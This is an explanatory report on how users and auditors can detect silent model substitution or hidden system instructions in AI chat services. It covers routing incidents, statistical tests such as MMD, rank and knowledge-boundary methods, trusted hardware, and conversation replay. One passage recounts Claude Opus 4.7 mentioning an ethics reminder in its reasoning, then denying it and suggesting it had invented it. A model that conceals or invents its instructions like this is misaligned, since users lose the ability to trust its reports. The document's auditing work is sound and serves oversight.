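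OpenAI then made the switches easier to see. A test version of Codex's command-line program already showed a message when OpenAI rerouted a request, and OpenAI promised the same in its other Codex apps within days. In mid-February, OpenAI (2026) changed the program to detect a downgrade from the model name in the response header, which is information the servers send with each reply. Like the log, the notice therefore depends on information from the servers, and users of an older version could have had one without the other.

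Developers who called GPT-5.3-Codex directly were supposed to get an error with the code "cyber_policy" when OpenAI revoked their access, according to a plan that a user quotes in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. That error would be hard to mistake for a worse answer, whereas a Codex subscriber who got no notice had to infer what had happened from the tone and speed of the responses.

### Reports about GPT-5.6 in August 2026

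The evidence from ChatGPT in August 2026 is less complete. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user reports one request from 23 August, with its ID and the time to the second. The browser had requested GPT-5.6 Thinking at extended effort, but the response data named GPT-5.5 mini. The user saw no notice about a usage limit or a fallback.

This is a good report because OpenAI could look up the request. Everyone else has to rely on the user's account, although several people independently described the same pair of model names. The user also noted that normal routing returned on 26 August, between about 13:00 and 17:30 Shanghai time, which fits the date of the forum post saying OpenAI had fixed a routing fault.

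Another subscriber in the same thread spent four days on GPT-5.5 mini without explanation before seeing a banner warning that someone else might be using the account. The subscriber called this a false positive and said that securing the account had not helped. The delay is a reason not to rule out an account restriction just because the app hasn't mentioned one.

The same subscriber later bought a subscription on a new account and selected high effort. The banner was gone, but ChatGPT answered a complex astrophysics problem immediately, with many errors and no sign of reasoning. The answer could have come from a small model or from GPT-5.6 failing to reason. The subscriber doesn't give a model name from the new account's data, so it is unclear which.

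OpenAI confirmed part of this. According to a reply in the thread, its team deployed a fix that helped some affected users, and the company had also acknowledged limiting access to models because of account activity. It did not say publicly which explanation applied to which user. The reports are therefore credible evidence that the servers returned the name of a smaller model, but the reason for each switch is uncertain.

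GPT-5.6 also had a visible safety check, which seems to be a separate mechanism. OpenAI says that when a request needs extra checking, the user may see a message and an offer to retry with the faster GPT-5.6 Luna. The company promises not to silently switch models "through this control". The August reports don't show that OpenAI broke this promise, because it covers only this control and the reports named GPT-5.5 mini. If recent activity has set off account-level checks, they can temporarily slow every request to the larger GPT-5.6 models, including harmless ones. A delay after a flagged message therefore doesn't necessarily mean that another model is answering.

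### Status pages

A status page is useful when a fault affects many people at once. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) reported errors from the company supplying GPT-5.3-Codex and said it was automatically rerouting traffic. This would have given a developer who noticed a change in the model's replies that day a plausible explanation. But GitHub did not say in the update where the traffic went, so it could have gone to another model or to the same model on other servers.

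To judge whether an incident caused a change, a reader needs to compare their times as well as their dates. The Codex user's log entry for GPT-5.2 is from 20:41 UTC on 12 February. That day, a faulty update cut successful ChatGPT conversation requests by up to about 35% and caused errors in some Codex operations (OpenAI, 2026). The incident began at 21:20 UTC, 39 minutes after the log entry, so it can't have caused that switch.

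An empty status page proves much less. OpenAI warns that a model may be unavailable even when the page lists no incident. It also explains in an April notice, *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026), that its availability figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error. A problem on a few thousand accounts could be too small to show up in such an average. A provider also has no obvious reason to list a working safety router as an incident.

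### What published prompts leave out

A published system prompt can explain a change that looks suspicious. Willison compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that Anthropic had added an instruction to keep replies concise and caveats brief. It had also told Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". A user who moved to Fable 5.1 and got shorter, plainer answers could reasonably suspect these instructions, though the new model's training might also be the cause.

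Using the right version of a prompt matters because Anthropic sometimes changes a prompt without releasing a new model, as it did twice for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic keeps old versions online, and Willison's public collection lists them by date and shows the differences.

These prompts cover the Claude website and mobile app. Anthropic does not publish the ones for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tool for office work. The operator of Dana's soap assistant writes that assistant's prompt, so Dana can't learn from Anthropic's site what her chatbot was told about lye.

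Even for the Claude app, the published text is incomplete, and it can be hard to learn what is missing. Fable 5's prompt allowed Claude to use a tool to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. Fable 5.1's prompt no longer mentions the tool, but the chatbot could still give Willison detailed rules for using it. A reader comparing only the two prompts might think Anthropic had removed the tool.

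Those rules may not match the unpublished text. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026 and could include older published prompts that mention the tool, so the model could have produced the rules by combining memorized parts of those prompts with plausible guesses.

### Asking the chatbot

Dana's most obvious option is to ask the chatbot which model it is and whether anyone has told it to be formal. The answer is weak evidence because a model has no reliable way to look up its own name. It can repeat a name from its context or guess one from its training data, which may contain more information about earlier models than about the current one.

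If the product puts the selected model's name in the context, a replacement model may repeat that name. This could explain the replies in the thread LyraHalewick started. The second user asked the chatbot to identify itself in at least 20 messages, and it always named the selected model, even when the website attributed the reply to another model. Nick Turley said in 2025 that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but its answer is reliable only if the product supplies the right name.

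A chatbot can also be right about which model it is. In the forum post *Issue*, a user had selected GPT-5.6 Thinking, but the chatbot identified itself as GPT-5.5-mini. A debugging panel showed the same name, which makes the report worth taking seriously. In *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days*, Phoebe2 had only the chatbot's answers as evidence. It called itself GPT-5.5 Thinking and gave its knowledge cutoff as August or December 2025, while the user expected February 2026. One model shouldn't have two cutoffs, so at least one of those answers was probably a guess.

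Answers about hidden instructions are even less reliable. If Dana asks, "Were you just told to be stricter with me?", the question suggests an explanation, and the chatbot may agree and make up the instruction's wording. It may also deny a real instruction because it was told to keep it private or because the instruction is no longer in its context.

Both kinds of error could explain a 2026 report about Claude Opus 4.7, *The first rule of ethics reminders*. Before the author had asked about any ethics reminder, Claude's visible reasoning mentioned that one had been triggered. In its next reply, Claude denied that the reminder existed, and it later suggested that it had made the reminder up. The author wondered whether Claude was concealing a real reminder, partly because its reasoning seemed to refer to an instruction not to tell users about it.

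The author presents this as exploratory. All the sessions came from one account, nobody had repeated them under controlled conditions, and the author had not ruled out that Claude invented the reminder. To check for this, the author tried to test whether Claude would also confirm a reminder with a made-up name, but by then Claude's app was moving such requests to the older Claude Sonnet 4, so the test never reached Opus 4.7.

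Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 4.7 helps a little, because it includes an ethics reminder among those the model may receive, so the name was real. But Claude could have read the name in its system prompt and wrongly assumed that the reminder had just arrived. The denial is equally ambiguous. If the reminder was in the context for only one turn, Claude may have been correctly describing what it could read on the next turn.

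The post's strongest evidence is that Claude mentioned the reminder unprompted, so no leading question could have suggested it. The later conversations are much weaker evidence. When Claude read a draft of the post, its reasoning again treated the reminder as real, but the draft already contained that claim.

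## Testing whether a different model answered

Users often can't see the response fields that name the model, and the name is sometimes wrong. An auditor can also test the replies themselves, by collecting some from a trusted copy of the expected model (the reference) and some from the service in doubt, then checking whether one model could have produced both sets. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) named this problem and introduced its usual formulation.

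Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference gives reply y to prompt x, and S(y | x) the probability that the service gives it. The auditor chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: S(y | x) = P(y | x) for every prompt tested

H₁: S(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) for at least one of them

The auditor starts by assuming H₀ and rejects it only if the replies would be very surprising under that assumption.

### False alarms and missed switches

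Suppose the auditor has a good probe, meaning a test question that two models answer differently. The probe is "Pick one: lavender or rosemary". The model Dana expects picks lavender 20% of the time, and the other picks it 80% of the time.

The auditor asks the reference model and the service the same question seven times each. The reference model answers "lavender" once, and the service does so six times. To see how easily chance could produce this gap, the auditor runs a permutation test, pooling the 14 answers and dealing them at random into two groups of seven. Of the 3,432 possible deals, 100 leave the groups at least as uneven as the real ones, so the p-value is 100/3,432, or 2.9%. This is below the 5% significance level, so the auditor rejects H₀, the hypothesis that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

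At the 5% level, up to 5% of tests on an unchanged service will give a false alarm, so someone who tests 20 unchanged services can expect about one.

The opposite error is to miss a real switch. If the service had answered "lavender" only four times, the p-value would have been 27% and the auditor would not have rejected H₀, even if the other model had written every reply. Power is the probability of detecting a difference that exists, so a test with 80% power misses one switch in five. A service that has switched models can easily pass a test with low power, so passing one is weak evidence of which model it runs.

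### Comparing replies as text

Most replies are longer than one word, and two long replies from the same model are rarely identical. Gao and colleagues therefore needed a way to measure how similar replies are. They used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which starts with a function k that scores the similarity of any two replies:

MMD = (average k between two reference replies) + (average k between two service replies) − 2 × (average k between a reference reply and a service reply)

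If one model wrote both sets, replies from different sets resemble each other as much as replies from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero. The version of k that worked best in their tests counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. For the lavender probe, k is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two answers from the expected model match 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²), as do two from the other model, but an answer from one model matches an answer from the other only 32% of the time. After a full switch, the MMD is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72. The auditor estimates the MMD from the collected replies and gets a p-value by shuffling them between the two sets.

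In simulations, Gao and colleagues had models continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, ten times each. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Full changes of model were easier to detect. The test detected every swap among 13 models except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

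The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that serve a particular model) offering four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Replies from one of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the real Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The results are too old to describe those companies now.

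The same statistic can compare actions. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to an agent's choice of tool, with k equal to 1 when two responses to the same type of prompt choose the same option. An auditor could use this on a chatbot that decides when to search the web.

### Ranking replies against a local copy

An auditor who can run the expected model gets more information from each reply. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the service once and to their own copy 100 times. The test has three steps:

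1. Use the copy to score every reply. For each token, find its position in the copy's list of likely next tokens, take the logarithm, and average over the reply.
2. Find the rank of the service's reply among the copy's 100 replies. A rank of 0.30 means that 30 of them scored lower.
3. Do this for 100 prompts and check whether the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the service runs the same model, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. If another model writes the replies, they tend to look unusual to the copy and the ranks bunch together. For n ranks in increasing order, r₁ to rₙ, the statistic is

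ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

Four evenly spread ranks, such as 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, give about 0.02, while four bunched ranks, such as 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, give about 0.94.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over shares of altered replies ranging from none to all. Against a heavily compressed Gemma model (4 bits per weight), the average was 0.39, compared with 0.21 for MMD. Against a lightly compressed one (8 bits), both averaged about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate. The test also detected hidden system prompts meant to remove a model's safeguards, with average power between 0.86 and 0.90. The test is therefore useful for finding tampering, but an auditor can't tell from the result whether the model or the prompt has changed.

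The test requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-6. The companies that own those models could use it on their own services.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for commercial models that needs only their text. It uses questions that one model answers the same way every time but that other models often answer differently. The answer can be wrong, as long as the model repeats it. The boiling point of water is too widely known to work, and a model asked about something extremely obscure may guess differently each time. One question for GPT-5.4 asks for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a silicon compound, and the stored answer is 126°C.

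The auditor first has the reference model generate questions about obscure facts in fields such as chemistry, astronomy and programming, and keeps the ones it answers consistently under different settings. The auditor then asks the reference model those questions again, measures how often it contradicts its stored answers, and calculates a cautious upper limit for that rate. Finally, the auditor asks the service the same questions and flags it if that many mismatches would have less than a 5% chance of occurring with the mismatch rate at the upper limit.

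Suppose the reference contradicts 4 of 200 stored answers, a rate of 2%. Chance could have made that figure too low, so the method uses the upper end of a one-sided 99% confidence interval, which is 5.7%. At a rate of 5.7%, the probability of 18 or more mismatches in 200 is 3.8%, so the auditor would flag a service with 18 mismatches but not one with 17.

Fang and colleagues tested this method on 16 commercial models. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper than the expected model or in the same price class, and it flagged none of the 16 controls in which the model was unchanged. In September 2026 they repeated the controls with new questions for 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, again without a false alarm. With only 44 controls in total, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. A test of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67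 once the questions are prepared.

The method is weaker when the replacement is a stronger model, because a stronger model often gets the same obscure facts right. It detected 72 of 85 switches to a more expensive class of model. An auditor could therefore miss a router that sends hard or sensitive questions to a stronger model.

The stored answers can also go out of date. After about six months, 10 of 11 models still matched their original answers, but GLM-5 contradicted 16.5% of them, up from 4.2%. A tester who relies on old answers could falsely accuse a service that had passed on every request correctly.

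### Comparing token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of likely tokens along with the text. For the lavender probe, an auditor could then read the probability, near 20% or near 80%, from a single response instead of estimating it from many answers.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service just the letter "x" and request one token. The response includes the logarithms of the probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because a server processes requests from several users together, so the researchers repeat the request and average the values for each token. They then compare the averages from two periods, using the mean absolute difference across tokens as the test statistic and a permutation test to calculate the p-value.

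This method could detect a single step of extra training on small open-weight models. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of which were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted would not give details and two did not reply, so the causes are unknown.

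The main obstacle is access to probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists Anthropic among the companies that did not offer them in March 2025.

An auditor can get some of the same sensitivity from text alone by choosing prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. Suppose the two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to more than 99%, because dividing the scores by such a low temperature magnifies the difference between them. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) find these prompts by sending random inputs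 three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only tests. It is well suited to detecting that a service has changed since last week, but the cause could be a new model, a new system prompt or a server fault.

### When only some turns go to another model

The calculations so far assume that another model writes every reply. A router may send it only some of them. If P is the distribution of the expected model's replies, Q that of the other model's replies, and e the share of turns the router sends to the other model, the service's replies follow a mixture:

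S = (1 − e)P + eQ

With the lavender probe and e = 5%, the service answers "lavender" 23% of the time (0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%). The auditor has to distinguish 23% from 20%, a much smaller gap than between 80% and 20%.

The usual approximation for the number of replies needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the rate of "lavender" from the reference, and p₂ is the rate from the service. 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at 5% significance, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power.

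| Share of turns routed | "Lavender" from the service | Replies needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 7 |
| 50% | 50% | 36 |
| 20% | 32% | 206 |
| 10% | 26% | 769 |
| 5% | 23% | 2,940 |

The gap between the two rates shrinks in proportion to e, and the formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the routed share means the test needs about four times as many samples. The MMD shrinks with the square of e, from 0.72 after a full switch to 0.0018 at 5%. The approximation is rough for very small groups. A standard correction raises the 7 to about 10 but barely changes the larger figures.

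The Claude Sonnet 4 server fault affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak. If the faulty replies had differed from normal ones as much as the two models do on the lavender probe, an auditor would have needed about 110,000 replies per group to detect the fault at the start and 314 at the peak.

Cai and colleagues saw the same problem in an experiment with the MMD test. When 20% of the replies came from a compressed version of a Llama model, the test's detection rate was barely higher than its false alarm rate.

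A better probe can greatly reduce the number of replies needed. Suppose the expected model almost never gives a certain answer, but the other model gives it 80% of the time. If 5% of requests go to the other model, the answer appears in about 4% of replies, so 40 replies have an 80% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.96⁴⁰). To keep the false-alarm rate below 5%, the expected model must give the answer less than about once in 800 replies. With a probe this good, the number of replies needed grows in proportion to 1/e instead of 1/e², where e is the fraction of requests that go to the other model.

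Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, look for such telltale answers by asking models for random digits or short random strings. Models' output isn't truly random, and each model's is biased in its own way, such as favouring certain digits or avoiding long runs. A classifier estimates how likely it is that the expected model wrote each string, and a very unlikely string counts as telltale. For the typical pair of commercial models, sets of about 64 replies were enough to distinguish quite reliably between an honest service and one that routed 5% of requests to a different model. The number needed fell to 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%.

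These figures come from ranking honest and mixed sets of replies against each other. The test with a fixed false-alarm limit needed more replies. With 80 replies and 30% routing, it had an average power of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That result excludes 54 of the 272 pairs, mainly closely related models, which the researchers had judged too hard to tell apart.

The tells can also provide an estimate of the routed share. If a is the rate of tells from the expected model, q the rate from the other model and f the rate from the service, then

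e ≈ (f − a) / (q − a)

For example, if tells appear in 5% of the expected model's replies, 65% of the other model's and 11% of the service's, the estimated share of replies from the other model is (11 − 5)/(65 − 5), or 10%. The auditor can't know q, the other model's rate, without knowing which model it is.

Knowledge-boundary questions are worse at detecting occasional routing. When Fang and colleagues simulated two rounds of questions, the test had a 95% chance of detecting routing only if the router sent enough requests to another model. The minimum share ranged from 15% to 55%, depending on the pair of models.

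### When a probe never triggers the switch

In these formulas, e is the share of the auditor's probes that reach the other model, which may be very different from the share of Dana's turns that do. Suppose a classifier sends only questions about lye to another model. An auditor opens 10,000 new chats and, in each one, asks the model to pick lavender or rosemary. None mentions lye, so the expected model answers every time and e is zero. The service passes the test even if another model wrote Dana's eighth reply.

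Collecting more replies can't fix this. The probe has to follow the text that triggered the switch, so the auditor needs to replay the conversation. The auditor may also need to use Dana's account, in case the provider has restricted it.

With sticky routing, repeated probes within one conversation may not be independent, because a single decision can determine which model writes the next 50 replies. Those replies can help identify the model, but together they provide only about as much evidence as one reply about how often the router switches. An auditor who counted each one separately would be far too confident in the estimated switching rate. Fang and colleagues allow for this in their routing test by treating up to ten questions sent in one request as a single observation.

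Passing a test during one period also doesn't show that a service will stay consistent afterwards, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Real Money, Fake Models*, which tested unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini.

### When the same model fails the test

If the test rejects H₀, the replies probably follow different distributions. A new model could cause this, but so could a different context or temperature.

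A missing space can be enough to make a model fail the MMD test. Zhu and colleagues found that one provider's Mistral model failed every time, although the rank-based test rarely flagged it. The provider's software was removing the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character. When the researchers put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

Fang and colleagues measured how often ordinary differences in prompts and settings cause false alarms. They ran five models in six setups, including finance and customer-support prompts, different temperatures and added reference documents. The table gives the results for three of the tests they compared.

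| Test | Same model, wrongly flagged | Different model, correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-boundary questions | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| Random strings | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |

MMD's perfect detection score means little here, since it flagged almost everything. Fang and colleagues designed the winning method. MMD is also meant to detect any difference in the replies, so in a sense it was working correctly. But that makes it a poor way to compare Dana's soap assistant with the same Claude model called directly, because the assistant's system prompt alone would probably lead the test to flag a difference.

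Knowledge-boundary questions are better suited to testing a finished product. Fang and colleagues also asked them through coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which add long system prompts, and got no false alarms in four trials. An instruction can still cause a false alarm if it changes how the model answers factual questions. When the system prompt included an instruction to give approximate answers, one model's mismatch rate rose to 20% and the test wrongly flagged it as a different model. An operator who added such an instruction mid-conversation could make it look as though the model had changed.

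Whether a quantized model counts as a different one depends on what the provider promised the customer. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that offered the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in the software that runs the model, so the result doesn't show that any provider substituted another model.

In their study of unofficial resellers, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a difference in behaviour as evidence of a substitution only if the replies also match a specific other model. They checked 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a tool that compares a model's answers to set questions with a database of known models, and 11 failed. When Fang and colleagues set the tool up for their own comparison, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 unchanged models. At that rate, seven or eight of 24 endpoints would fail even if all of them served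 the advertised model, so some of the 11 failures may be false positives. Scores on medical exam questions are stronger evidence that something was wrong with the service. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers tested. These were unofficial services, many of them run by individuals, so we can infer little about an official app from these results.

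### Trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues audited ways to detect a model substitution in 2025 and found serious weaknesses in every method that relies on text. Earlier classifiers had recognised different models' writing with about 98% accuracy, but the ones they trained to separate models from their quantized (compressed) versions were about 50% accurate, the same as guessing. When asked what they were, models gave at most a family name and a developer. Benchmarks barely helped to detect quantization either. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%.

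Comparing replies word for word also failed. The researchers set several services and their own local copies of the models to choose the most likely token every time, which should remove the randomness. Across 100 prompts, the services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones because of small differences in hardware and software. Token probabilities gave a stronger signal, but checking them against a reference required the model's weights.

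Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a provider determined to deceive them. Fang and colleagues later got much better results with their knowledge-boundary test than Cai's team found for the methods it examined, but they describe it as a screening test and say that anything it flags needs further evidence.

Dana also can't use statistical tests to prove which model wrote one particular reply, because they compare sets of replies. Checking a single reply generally takes the provider's cooperation. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts MMD and rank-based tests with verification that uses a shared sampling seed, the number that fixes the random draws. If the auditor knows the seed, the reference model should choose nearly the same tokens as the service did.

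Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that the computer's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software and model weights are running inside. A user's device could check that statement against a published fingerprint of the expected model. The researchers compared the performance of Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection.

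| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

The chip produced only 3% fewer tokens when handling 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service operates. This suggests that speed is not the main obstacle, although the test used a small model on one chip and the largest models run on many chips.

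Adoption is harder because providers would have to install suitable hardware, offer attestations and publish fingerprints of their models. Outsiders would also need to inspect the software that runs the model, or they would not know what the attestation covered. Users would still have to trust the company that made the chip.

If Dana's assistant attached an attestation to every reply, she could check whether the model had changed at turn 8. An attestation that covered only the weights would not reveal an added instruction. To rule out an added instruction, Dana would need the attestation to also cover the software that assembles the context, and she would need some way to check what that software added to her message.

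## Telling an unseen instruction from a model switch

Dana's soap assistant doesn't attach attestations to its replies. Even if a statistical test rejects the expected model, she won't know from that result whether the operator added an instruction or a second model took over. She can get closer to an answer by rerunning the conversation under each explanation and checking which explanation tends to produce replies like the eighth one.

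### Replaying the conversation

A replay requires a programming interface, where a developer can supply the earlier replies word for word, so Dana may need help from someone who can program. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save the conversation. Copy every message and reply, along with the time, any model label, any attached files and whether memory and web search were on. An operator should save the full requests, including text that the app hides.
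2. Mark the first changed reply. Dana already believes it is the eighth, so someone who hasn't heard her theory should rate the replies for tone in shuffled order.
3. Write down the rival causes and the features to count.
4. Replay the turn. Send the first seven turns exactly as they happened, then the eighth message, and collect at least 50 replies under each condition. Alternate between the conditions, so that a server fault during the test affects all of them.
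5. Count how often each feature appears under each condition, and compare the results with the real reply.

The basic comparison has three conditions. In the first, the model named on the reply answers with only its usual system prompt. In the second, the same model answers with an added instruction, either a published one or one an operator might plausibly write. In the third, the suspected second model answers without that instruction. If the assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's fallback rules make Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the obvious candidates for the second model.

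All three conditions use the seven original replies. If each model wrote its own, the conversations would differ before turn 8, and a difference in the eighth reply could come from the earlier replies.

The auditor has to choose the features in advance because anyone can find something odd in a reply they already suspect. If Dana looks for 20 independent features that each appear in 5% of ordinary replies, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one by luck. A few trial replays can show which features differ between the conditions. An auditor who picks a feature after reading the eighth reply should test it on the ninth or tenth.

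Fifty replies are enough to find large differences but give only a rough estimate of how often a rare feature appears. If a feature appears in 2 of 50 replies, its true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. More replies are fairly cheap. At Claude Opus 5.5's price, the input for 150 replays of a 10,000-token conversation costs $6, even without caching.

The auditor should also replay a turn from before the change. Suppose the named model uses Dana's name in only 10% of replays of turn 5, although the real chatbot used it in all seven early replies. The replay would then be missing something that made the chatbot friendly, such as a line in the operator's system prompt, and the results for turn 8 would be misleading too.

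### Features that separate the two causes

An added instruction mostly changes the behaviour it mentions. If the operator asks for formal safety information, the replies should become more formal and contain more warnings. But a different model may also be more formal and cautious, so the change Dana noticed first may not help much in telling the two causes apart. The auditor needs to compare features of the replies that the instruction wouldn't obviously affect.

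A chatbot's factual knowledge is one of the best clues to whether the model has been switched. An injected line about safety shouldn't change the boiling point a model gives for an obscure chemical, but a different model may give another answer. The evidence for a switch is especially strong if the replies contain the same unusual mistakes as the suspected second model. Instructions can still affect the results. When Fang and colleagues told a model to give approximate answers, their test misidentified it as a different model. Web search can also hide a real difference by supplying both models with the same facts, so *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) compares models with search turned off. It also avoids asking models for their version because a system prompt can easily change the answer, as Cai and colleagues showed by telling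 three non-Llama models that they were Llama.

Unrelated writing habits help distinguish an unseen instruction from a model switch because they tend to survive instructions. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which of four open-weight models had written a reply, and it was right 96.3% of the time. Accuracy was still 93.0% when they told the models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. It was only 59.8% among four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5, so a switch within one family could leave most habits unchanged.

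An instruction can also change a habit it never mentions. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, told a small model that it loved owls and should fill its answers with that love. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change in a shop. Even after Amram removed every answer that mentioned animals or nature, 56% of the rest used the first person, compared with 4% without the instruction. Someone who saw only the answers might have suspected a different model. The auditor therefore has to measure how the instruction affects each habit, including those it doesn't mention.

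Instructions seem to affect a chatbot's choice of tools less than they affect its wording. *AgentProv* offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which it picks. In tests that added system prompts to five small models without changing the models themselves, this method wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 cases. The MMD test and the rank-based test, which both use the text of the replies, did so in 10 and 8 cases. For three of the five models, a system prompt containing a single space was enough to make the MMD test wrongly report a different model.

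The advantage was smaller with a prompt for agents that told the model to make one correctly formatted tool call. With that prompt, the tool-choice test gave false alarms for two of six models. With a general safety prompt, which is closer to Dana's case, it gave none, while the MMD test gave false alarms for four models and the rank-based test for all six.

Token counts can help an operator or developer who receives them with each reply. *AgentProv* compared the input counts reported by 75 services with the counts expected from the text sent. Nine services consistently reported between 1 and 25 extra tokens, a sign that they had added hidden text. Switching models can also change the count, as in Anthropic's example of a fallback, because models may divide the same text into tokens differently.

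Comparing token counts for messages of different lengths can distinguish an unseen instruction from a model switch. A 50-token instruction raises the count from 1,000 to 1,050 for a short message and from 10,000 to 10,050 for a long one. A model that divides text into 8% more tokens raises those counts to 1,080 and 10,800. This check fails if both models divide text the same way, or if the provider leaves the text it adds out of the count.

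A change in speed is weaker evidence of a model switch. Models write at different rates, while a short instruction adds very little computation. The auditor should measure tokens per second after the first word appears, not the total wait, because an expired cache or a safety check can delay the start and an instruction to be brief shortens the reply without changing the writing speed. However, a busy server can slow the same model down, and a second model may write at the same speed as the first.

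Comparing many replies can also help, because settings that apply to every request tend to shift all the replies together, whereas occasional routing to another model leaves a few odd replies among many normal ones. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use this difference to audit open-weight models. They run the advertised model themselves and calculate how improbable each reply is under that model. They then adjust for the temperature that best explains the whole batch and count the replies that are still extreme.

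The method gave false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 ordinary services. When another model wrote 10% of 200 replies, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting this in 13 of 16 tests. But it also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of those with longer ones. In one set of tests, it almost never detected replacement by the previous release of the same Qwen model. An instruction that appears only when a classifier fires would, like an occasional model switch, produce a few odd replies among many normal ones.

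### Testing for a particular instruction

An auditor who has a specific instruction in mind can use a statistical test to check whether the replies are consistent with it. *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (Levin et al., 2025) introduced one such test. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) explains the method and applies it to hidden political and religious instructions.

The auditor asks two systems the same questions, repeating each question several times. Software converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the embeddings for each system and measures how similar the two averages are. A permutation test then gives the p-value by shuffling replies between the systems. It shuffles only replies to the same question, because replies to different questions, such as one about lye and one about lavender, differ in meaning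 whatever the instruction.

Kröger and Barkett tested pairs of system prompts on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. In some pairs, the second prompt added a religious outlook or belief in a conspiracy theory, and in others the two prompts were the same. Across all their experiments, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and gave 5 false alarms in 196 unchanged pairs. With Grok 4's long published prompt, it detected all 37 changes and gave no false alarms in 13 unchanged pairs, though all 37 changes used the same altered prompt.

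These results assume that the model stays the same. If a second model had answered, the test would probably also detect a difference. Even a typing error in the system prompt can produce a detectable difference, according to Kröger and Barkett's account of the earlier work. To use the test for Dana, the auditor would compare the assistant's replies with replays under each suspected cause. If the replies matched the instruction condition and clearly differed from the other two, that would support an instruction as the cause. The test needs many replies from the assistant, and Dana has only one. She could regenerate the eighth reply several times if the app allows it, though the app might route those requests differently.

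*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows for a change of model. It checks whether replies are closer in meaning to those from a known prompt or to those from an unrelated prompt on the same subject. The study used four commercial models, eight sets of questions and 288,000 replies. The prompt to be recognised was always a reworded version of the known one.

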